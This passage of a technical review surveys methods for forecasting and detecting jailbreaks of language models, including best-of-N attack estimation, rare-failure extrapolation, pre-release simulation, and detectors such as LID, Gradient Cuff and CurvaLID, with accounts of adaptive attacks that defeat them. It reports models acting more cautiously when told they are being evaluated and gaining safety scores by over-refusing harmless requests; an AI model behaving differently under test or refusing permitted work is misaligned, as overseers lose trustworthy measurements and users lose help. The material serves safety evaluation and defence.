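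The same distances can help a developer choose a defence. Helm and colleagues optimised defences, each an example refusal placed before the prompt, for some models and then tried them on others. The defences worked better on models that were close on the map to the ones they were optimised for. But they also made models refuse harmless prompts more often, by about as much as they reduced successful attacks.

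Using the map requires other models' responses to the same probes. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) offers a version for models that have answered different prompts. It cautions that the missing responses aren't random, because which benchmarks a model is tested on depends on its developer, release date and expected performance.

### Choosing more informative prompts

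Item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, ignores the text of the responses and uses only whether each one was safe. It gives each model an ability θ, and each prompt a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The probability of a safe response is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals the prompt's difficulty responds safely half the time. The difficulty is a kind of boundary, but on the scale of model ability instead of in the space of prompts. The discrimination determines how sharply the probability of a safe response changes around that boundary.

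Helm and colleagues compared their map with the simplest version, the Rasch model, which gives all prompts the same discrimination. With ten or more probes, the Rasch model was more accurate than the map alone. With five probes, the Rasch model's average error was 12.5 percentage points, and combining it with the map and the observed rate reduced the error to 10.8. The map therefore contains some information that the pattern of safe and unsafe responses does not.

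Evaluators can also use the theory to choose which prompts to send. A prompt's information about a model is *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), where *P* is the model's chance of responding safely. This is 0.25*a*² when *P* is 50% but only about 0.02*a*², or a thirteenth as much, when *P* is 98%. An adaptive test sends the most informative prompt, updates its estimate of the model's ability from the response, and then chooses the next prompt.

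In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried this on eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. On three of the benchmarks, estimates of the full score from ten adaptively chosen prompts had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random ones. The advantage was smaller at 25 prompts, and at 50 prompts random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. As with the map, adaptive selection helps mainly when the evaluator can run only a few prompts.

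Adaptive tests can also separate models that look equally safe. In a collection of red-teaming prompts, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 95%. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) still found a wide range of abilities among them, because the estimate depends on which prompts a model failed as well as how many.

But susceptibility may not be a single quantity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation in ability between models, while three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well on two standard tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless ones, so a model can improve its safety score by refusing more requests, whether or not they are harmful.

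A short test can also mislead if a model behaves differently while being tested. When the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, the models' ability estimates rose sharply. A check for improbable response patterns caught only 35% of these cases. Comparing the estimates with the models' earlier ones caught 84%, but a newly trained model has no earlier estimate to compare.

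### More attempts can change the ranking

The map and the short tests predict a model's benchmark score, which is usually based on one response per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a score can miss harmful answers that appear over many samples, and can hide differences between models. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they always chose the most likely token. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

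Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the effect of many attempts from fewer. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If attackers have broken a share *S* of the requests after *n* attempts each, the predicted share after *N* attempts is

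1 − (1 − *S*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

The exponent α depends on how the chance of a successful jailbreak varies between requests, and it is small when many requests have a chance close to zero. If 60% of requests have been jailbroken after 100 attempts, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000 attempts with α = 0.4, but only 68% with α = 0.1. In tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25 according to its introduction. A simpler baseline was off by 12 points.

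### Forecasting rare failures

A deployed model also receives far more prompts than any test contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast how risky the worst of those prompts will be. They first measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if no response in the test showed that behaviour, some prompts will have come closer than others to eliciting it.

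They then extrapolate from the highest probabilities. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% (a single query) reaches 10⁻⁴. Going from the best in 100 to the best in 1,000 has changed the exponent from −6 to −4, which multiplies it by two-thirds. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase does the same:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
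|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^(−2.67), or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^(−1.78), or 1.7% | Forecast |

So if the worst query in a test succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will succeed about once in 60 attempts. The actual method converts each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, not just two points. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which is also used in computing the CLEVER score to estimate a network's steepest slope.

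Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

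Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because this was faster. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole responses and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error in this test fell to a factor of about 1.5.

The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. An attacker who learns from each refusal violates this assumption, and so do users who find new uses for a model. The experiments also spanned at most three orders of magnitude, while a popular model receives billions of queries.

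Measuring a tiny probability directly takes many samples. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a copy of the model that they push towards compliance along the refusal direction. They correct for this change by weighting each response, so a harmful response that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered copy as from the original counts as a thousandth of a response. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than the direct approach, but it requires access to the model's weights.

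Their estimates also show how much the wording of a request matters. They had another language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful request, with no attempt at a jailbreak. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A measure that records only whether a paraphrase crosses a 50% boundary would miss this increase.

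### What each method needs

| Method | What it predicts | What it requires | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of models | Success rate of a fixed set of attacks | A few responses from the new model, and records from dozens of others | The new model fails like the models near it |
| Item response theory | Score or rank on a benchmark | About 10 to 50 responses, and other models' results on the same prompts | Prompts keep the same difficulty for new models |
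| Extrapolation from the highest elicitation probabilities | Worst or total risk among many more queries | Hundreds of queries, with output probabilities or many samples for each | Future queries come from the same source, and the trend continues |
| Margin | How far one input is from a change of answer | Many passes through the model per input, usually with gradients | For text, a meaningful distance and a strong search |
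| Curvature | How the boundary bends near one input | Two gradient computations per direction | For text, a meaningful distance |

An outside evaluator can use the map and item response theory through an ordinary paid interface, whereas margins and curvature usually require the weights. A boundary measurement also describes only one input, so it has to be aggregated over many inputs to describe a whole model. For some image classifiers, attacking 500 images and measuring the logit margins of the rest gives a good estimate of robust accuracy. A similar estimate for jailbreaks would need a score that is quick to compute and tracks how easily an attack can move each request. One candidate, the refusal projection of the bare request, was a poor predictor in three of the four models tested.

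### How developers judge jailbreak risk before release

In their 2026 safety reports, the large developers judge jailbreak resistance mainly by attacking the model. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI bases its claim of greater robustness on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by staff and outsiders. It also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and launched new automated attacks. In a separate account of the model's development, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

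In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". The UK AI Security Institute compares models partly by how long its testers need to jailbreak them.

Neither company reports a distance to a decision boundary or a curvature in its summary of results, though either could use such measures internally. Their cards use similar terms, but not for geometric measures. In OpenAI's card, adjusting Astra's "refusal boundary" means training the model to be more cautious with users it has flagged as high-risk. In Anthropic's card, a "wider safety margin" means that the company's classifiers block more borderline requests.

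People can disagree even about whether an attack worked. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

Attack tests don't show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI developed to forecast this. Researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next response. An automated grader then counts the failures, and the failure rate is the forecast.

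For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. In categories where the researchers could also use OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated environment didn't match the real one. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average across all 20.

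The simulation has the advantage of looking like normal use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests from transcripts, it recognised at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. But the method can find only failures that occur in the sampled conversations. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

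## Detecting attacks from the geometry around them

A detector decides whether a particular incoming input is an attack, whereas simulations and attack tests estimate how often a model will fail. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) treats detection as a hypothesis test. The default hypothesis is that the input is legitimate, and the detector rejects that hypothesis if some score passes a threshold.

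Distance to the decision boundary can be used both to forecast where a model is fragile and to detect attacks, but the two uses can require opposite readings. Suppose an ordinary photograph lies 0.1 from the boundary. A forecast should mark it as fragile, but a detector should not flag it, because nobody has tampered with it. If an attacker pushes another photograph across the boundary to a distance of 5 beyond it, small changes no longer affect the model's answer. A forecast would then rate the image as safe, but a detector should flag it.

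An attacker who knows which traces of an attack a detector looks for can try to leave different ones. Detection results may therefore also stop being valid sooner than measurements of an untouched image's margin, which stays the same whether or not anyone knows about it.

### The boundary around an adversarial example

An adversarial example that has only just crossed the decision boundary has unusual surroundings, and the curvature detector of Fawzi and colleagues uses this by checking which way the nearby boundary bends. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, examined a much larger neighbourhood. They moved outwards from each CIFAR-10 image along 1,000 random directions at right angles to each other until the network's classification changed, then recorded the distance and the new category.

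The decision boundary was very close to adversarial examples from a standard optimisation attack in most directions, and most of those directions led back to the image's original category. The boundary was farther from ordinary images and the neighbouring categories were more mixed, though the difference in mixing was smaller on CIFAR-10 than on handwritten digits.

An existing defence used this pattern by taking a majority vote among the model's predictions on slightly altered copies of each input. It recovered the right answer for 95% of the adversarial digits and 71% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images. An attack by He and colleagues then reduced these figures to 1% and 5%. No threshold on the smallest or median distance to the boundary separated the new adversarial digits well from ordinary ones. But a classifier trained on the full list of distances and neighbouring categories told the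 new adversarial examples from ordinary images with 90.4% accuracy.

This is good evidence that an attack can be hard to detect in a small neighbourhood and still stand out in a larger one. Because the attack was not designed to evade detection in the larger neighbourhood, the result is only weak evidence that this method is dependable. He et al. leave open whether a more sophisticated attack could produce images with surroundings like those of an ordinary image. The measurement also takes at least 1,000 passes through the network per image.

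### Local intrinsic dimension

Examining how the training data are arranged around an input takes less computation. If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside it. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies the number by eight. The dimension of the data near a point can therefore be calculated from this growth rate, even if the data sit in a space with thousands of coordinates.

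Local intrinsic dimension (LID) turns this into a definition. If *F*(*r*) is the probability that a random data point lies within distance *r* of the input, then

LID = the limit of *r* × *F*′(*r*) / *F*(*r*) as *r* shrinks to zero

When *F*(*r*) is proportional to *r*^*m*, as it is for evenly spread data in *m* dimensions, this expression equals *m*. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances *r*₁ to *r*ₖ between the input and its *k* nearest neighbours:

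LID ≈ −1 / (average of ln(*r*ᵢ/*r*ₖ))

Suppose the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The logarithms of 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 4/4 average −0.59, and the LID estimate is the negative reciprocal of that average, 1.7. If the distances are 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.12 and the estimate is 8.5. Neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. Multiplying all the distances by ten leaves the estimate unchanged, so LID does not measure how crowded the area is. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two points that have the same average distance to their neighbours but LIDs of about 1.5 and 4.4.

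They expected adversarial examples to have a high LID. Real photographs vary in a limited number of ways, so they lie on something like low-dimensional sheets in the space of all possible images. An attack can change every pixel independently, which tends to push the image off its sheet. The image's nearest neighbours then come from several sheets, which together span more dimensions.

The detector compares each image with 100 randomly chosen normal training images and estimates the LID from the nearest 20 or 30. It repeats this at every layer of the network, measuring distance between the layer's internal values, and feeds the estimates to a linear classifier. Ma and colleagues trained that classifier on adversarial, normal and randomly noisy images. Across three image datasets and five attacks, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to almost 1.00, and it beat the two earlier detectors in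 every case. Its AUROC on the strongest attack was at least 0.976. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained only on the simplest attack still reached 0.82 to 0.93 on the other four.

Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on 1,000 images from each collection, and it failed every time against the full detector. But the attack had no limit on how much it could change an image, so it should always have succeeded, if only by turning the picture into a real photograph of something else. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that any failure of an unlimited attack shows that its search got stuck.

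A new test in the same paper confirmed this. Changing each input value by no more than 0.015 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The LID detector passed 97% of the adversarial images as benign, compared with 98% of unmodified images, so it could barely tell the two apart. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, also found LID ineffective on adversarial examples made using a different network.

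Ma and colleagues presented LID mainly as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a complete defence. The later results weaken the case for that use too, because a high LID may be a by-product of certain attacks rather than a property of adversarial examples in general. Researchers still propose detectors of this type. *GradID* (2025), for example, measures the intrinsic dimension of a network's gradients.

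### Robust detection and robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. Detection is therefore closer in difficulty to robust classification than it seems, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong, while a robust classifier has to give the right answer.

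Here, a robust detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It has to label the original image correctly, and for every altered version within distance ε it must either give the correct label or reject. Given such a detector, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects, search everything within ε/2 of the input for a point that it does not reject, and use the label of that point.

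Suppose ε is 8 and an attacker has moved an image by 4. The search is certain to find a point the detector accepts, because the original image is one and lies within 4 of the altered image. The search may find a different point, but any point within 4 of the altered image is within 8 of the original. The detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the label of the point found is correct.

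The reverse also holds. We can turn a classifier that is robust to changes of size 4 into a detector for changes of size 8 by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled point within 4 of it. If an attacker moves an image by 8 and the result passes this check, the point halfway between the two images must have the same label as the result, because it is within 4 of it. The halfway point is also within 4 of the original image, where the classifier is always right, so the label is correct. The drawback is that the detector also rejects any ordinary image within 4 of the boundary.

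Several conditions limit what the theorem means in practice:

- The search in the second step may be far too slow to run, so the theorem does not provide a usable classifier. It does need no extra training data. Tramèr argues that data, more than computing power, seem to limit robust classifiers, so a slow classifier with record robustness would still be a surprise.
- The measure of change must obey the triangle inequality, meaning that two steps of size 4 can never add up to more than 8. The usual way of measuring an adversarial patch, by the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not.
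- The detector has to withstand every possible change within ε. The theorem places no limit on how well a detector can recognise a fixed list of known attacks.

Tramèr used the result to check the claims of 14 published detectors. Where a paper reported only error rates, Tramèr subtracted the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary mistakes from 100% to get the robust accuracy that the paper implied. For 12 of the 14, the claim implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One of these was the LID detector, whose results on handwritten digits implied at least 99% accuracy against ℓ2 changes of size 2.1, when the best classifier managed 72%. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks but treated the results as evidence of general robustness.

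This does not prove the 12 claims were false, since one of the papers could have contained an unnoticed breakthrough, but later attacks broke many of the detectors. Defences with mathematical guarantees also fit the theorem closely, and weak attacks can't inflate their figures. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed classifier was correct on 39% of images for changes of up to 4/255, and the best guaranteed detector handled 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

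The theorem is less useful for checking claims about jailbreak detectors, because an attacker who can rewrite a prompt completely isn't confined to any distance ε. A detector that is robust within some distance may therefore be of little help.

### Gradient Cuff: how steeply does the refusal rate change?

Some detectors for language models measure the refusal boundary. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) starts from the observation that a model may refuse a jailbreak prompt on some attempts and comply on others. Its detector samples ten responses to a prompt and uses stock phrases to count the refusals. It blocks the prompt if more than half are refusals. This check tests which side of the refusal boundary the prompt is on.

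A prompt that passes goes on to a slope check, which asks how sharply the refusal rate changes nearby:

1. Pick a random direction in the space of token embeddings, and shift the embedding of every token in the prompt by the same small step in that direction.
2. Sample ten responses to the shifted prompt and find the share that are not refusals.
3. Subtract the share for the original prompt and divide by the step size, 0.02.
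4. Repeat for ten random directions, and combine the results into an estimate of the gradient.
5. Block the prompt if the gradient is longer than a threshold.

If the model complies with a jailbreak prompt eight times out of ten, but only three times out of ten after the prompt's embeddings are shifted by 0.02, the slope in that direction is (0.3 − 0.8)/0.02 = −25. A harmless request that gets ten helpful answers out of ten both before and after the shift has a slope of zero. The defender can feed the shifted embeddings directly into the model, so they don't need to match real words here, though the lack of a match does make embedding distance awkward for predicting jailbreaks.

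Hu and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 and Vicuna, both with 7 billion parameters, using six kinds of jailbreak based on 100 harmful requests. They set the threshold to refuse at most 5% of a separate set of harmless prompts. The table shows how much the slope check adds:

| Model | Checks used | Jailbreak prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Sampling only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
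| Llama 2 | Sampling and slope | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna | Sampling only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna | Sampling and slope | 74.3% | 3.4% |

These rates include prompts that passed both checks but that the model then refused by itself, so they don't measure detection alone. Vicuna refused 23% of the jailbreak prompts with no detector. The improvement from the slope check is therefore the best measure of what the local geometry contributes, and on Vicuna it is large. The benefit doesn't depend entirely on the stock phrases. With GPT-4 as the judge, the share of successful attacks on Vicuna fell from 46% to 13%.

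Adversarial suffixes gave the clearest signal. On Llama 2, the median gradient length for these attacks was 1,013, compared with a threshold of 429. That is about the highest value the procedure can produce, reached when the model always complies with the original prompt and always refuses after any of the ten shifts. The model seems to comply only in a very small region around such prompts. Fluent jailbreaks were harder to detect. Vicuna with both checks refused 89% of the suffix attacks but only 49% of prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that produces readable text.

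Some of the measured slope is sampling noise. Suppose Vicuna refuses a prompt one time in ten, whichever way the embeddings shift. The true slope would be zero, but with only ten responses per estimate, noise alone would typically give a gradient length of about 135, just above the Vicuna threshold of 131. The slope check therefore also flags prompts that the model occasionally refuses, which helps catch jailbreaks but could block harmless but borderline requests.

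The false alarm rates are rough estimates because they come from only 100 harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, only about one flag in 26 would be correct at the rates measured for Llama 2.

A full check requires 110 responses, though prompts that fail the sampling check need only ten. Even with the responses generated in parallel, a full check on Llama 2 took about 11 times as long as answering without the detector. The method also requires access to the model's embeddings, so it suits developers better than outside customers.

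Hu and colleagues ran adaptive tests with three of the attacks. In most cases the refusal rate fell by five percentage points or less, but for one attack on Vicuna it dropped from 69% to 36%. Because they designed both the detector and the tests, the results show only that the protection is at most this strong.

### CurvaLID: geometry inside another network

Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *CurvaLID* higher detection rates with much less computation, but their detector measures something different because it never runs the model it protects. It uses an existing language model to convert a prompt's words to vectors, then passes them through a small separate network, which they trained to recognise which of four collections a harmless prompt came from.

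Inside this network, the detector takes two kinds of measurement. One is the LID of the prompt as a whole, which averaged 19.5 for attack prompts and 3.5 for harmless ones. The other is what Yung and colleagues call text curvature. For two successive word vectors **u** and **v**, it is

angle between **u** and **v** / (1/‖**u**‖ + 1/‖**v**‖)

If the vectors are at right angles and both have length 2, the angle in radians and the text curvature are both 1.57. If both vectors have length 4, the text curvature is 3.14. Doubling the vectors' lengths therefore doubles this quantity, whereas doubling the size of an actual path would halve its curvature. Text curvature describes how much neighbouring words differ, with more weight on long vectors. It contains no information about the protected model's refusal boundary, so it can't show whether a prompt would succeed against that model.

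A classifier trained on the LID and the average text curvature at two layers was 99.2% accurate on 2,519 prompts. It caught every attack and passed 98.4% of the harmless prompts. LID alone gave an accuracy of about 96%.

The choice of prompts may have made this task easy. The harmless ones came from Orca, MMLU, AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA, which mostly contain tidy questions and instructions, with a median length of 106 characters. The attacks came from four other collections, including one of role-play prompts, one of requests followed by an optimised string of apparent nonsense, and one of altered mathematics problems, which are meant to cause wrong answers and aren't harmful requests. The harmless prompts and the attacks differ in style, length and source as well as intent. A network trained to recognise the four harmless collections might flag any text from another collection as unusual.

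When Yung and colleagues trained the detector with only two of the harmless collections and tested it on the other two, it still caught every attack, but the false alarm rate rose from 1.6% to 5.9%. The signal isn't limited to familiar sources, although familiarity helps. Removing the harmless prompts shorter than the median hardly changed the accuracy, but the median was only 106 characters, or about 20 words, which is far shorter than a typical role-play jailbreak. When they replaced the classifier with methods that learn without attack examples, accuracy fell to about 91%.

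The test on other languages shows the difficulty most clearly. The detector caught 99.3% of harmful prompts in nine languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Swahili. But the harmless prompts still came from the four English collections, so a program that flagged everything not written in English would have scored 100%.

A more convincing test would match the two groups by including long role-plays, pasted code and requests in many languages among the harmless prompts, and short, plainly worded prompts among the attacks. Until someone runs such a test, we know from the 99% figure that CurvaLID can separate these collections, but not how well it recognises attacks among the messages that a public chatbot receives.

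### Raising the attacker's costs

Adaptive tests in 2025 and 2026, such as those in *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), showed that detectors based on a model's internal representations can look nearly perfect against known jailbreaks and still fail against an attacker who takes the detector into account.

Defenders can reply that a detector is worthwhile if it makes attacks harder, even without stopping them all. After breaking an earlier detector, Derya and Sunar built a new one that compares a prompt's activations with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions. The new detector had an AUROC of 0.99 against the attack that broke the earlier one. Their strongest adaptive attack on it succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. These results are encouraging, but the detector's designers again carried out the attack themselves, and the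 LID detector also looked secure until other researchers tested it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than an otherwise equal one that takes one second. This is right if robustness means that no adversarial example exists within a given distance. The argument is less persuasive for a company that wants to reduce misuse, since some attackers will give up if an attack takes longer. If the cost of an attack rose in proportion to the computation it needs, a $300 attack would become a $3,900 one, which would deter a curious user but probably not a well-funded group.

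Detectors can also deter attackers, because a company can suspend an account after repeated flags. If a detector has a 74% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker has only about a 0.1% chance of making five attempts without a flag. But with a false alarm rate of 3.4%, a harmless user who sends 100 prompts would get three or four flags on average, so the company couldn't suspend accounts after just a few flags. The deterrent is weaker when attackers have their own copy of the model and the detector, because they can practise in private and send only the prompts that work.
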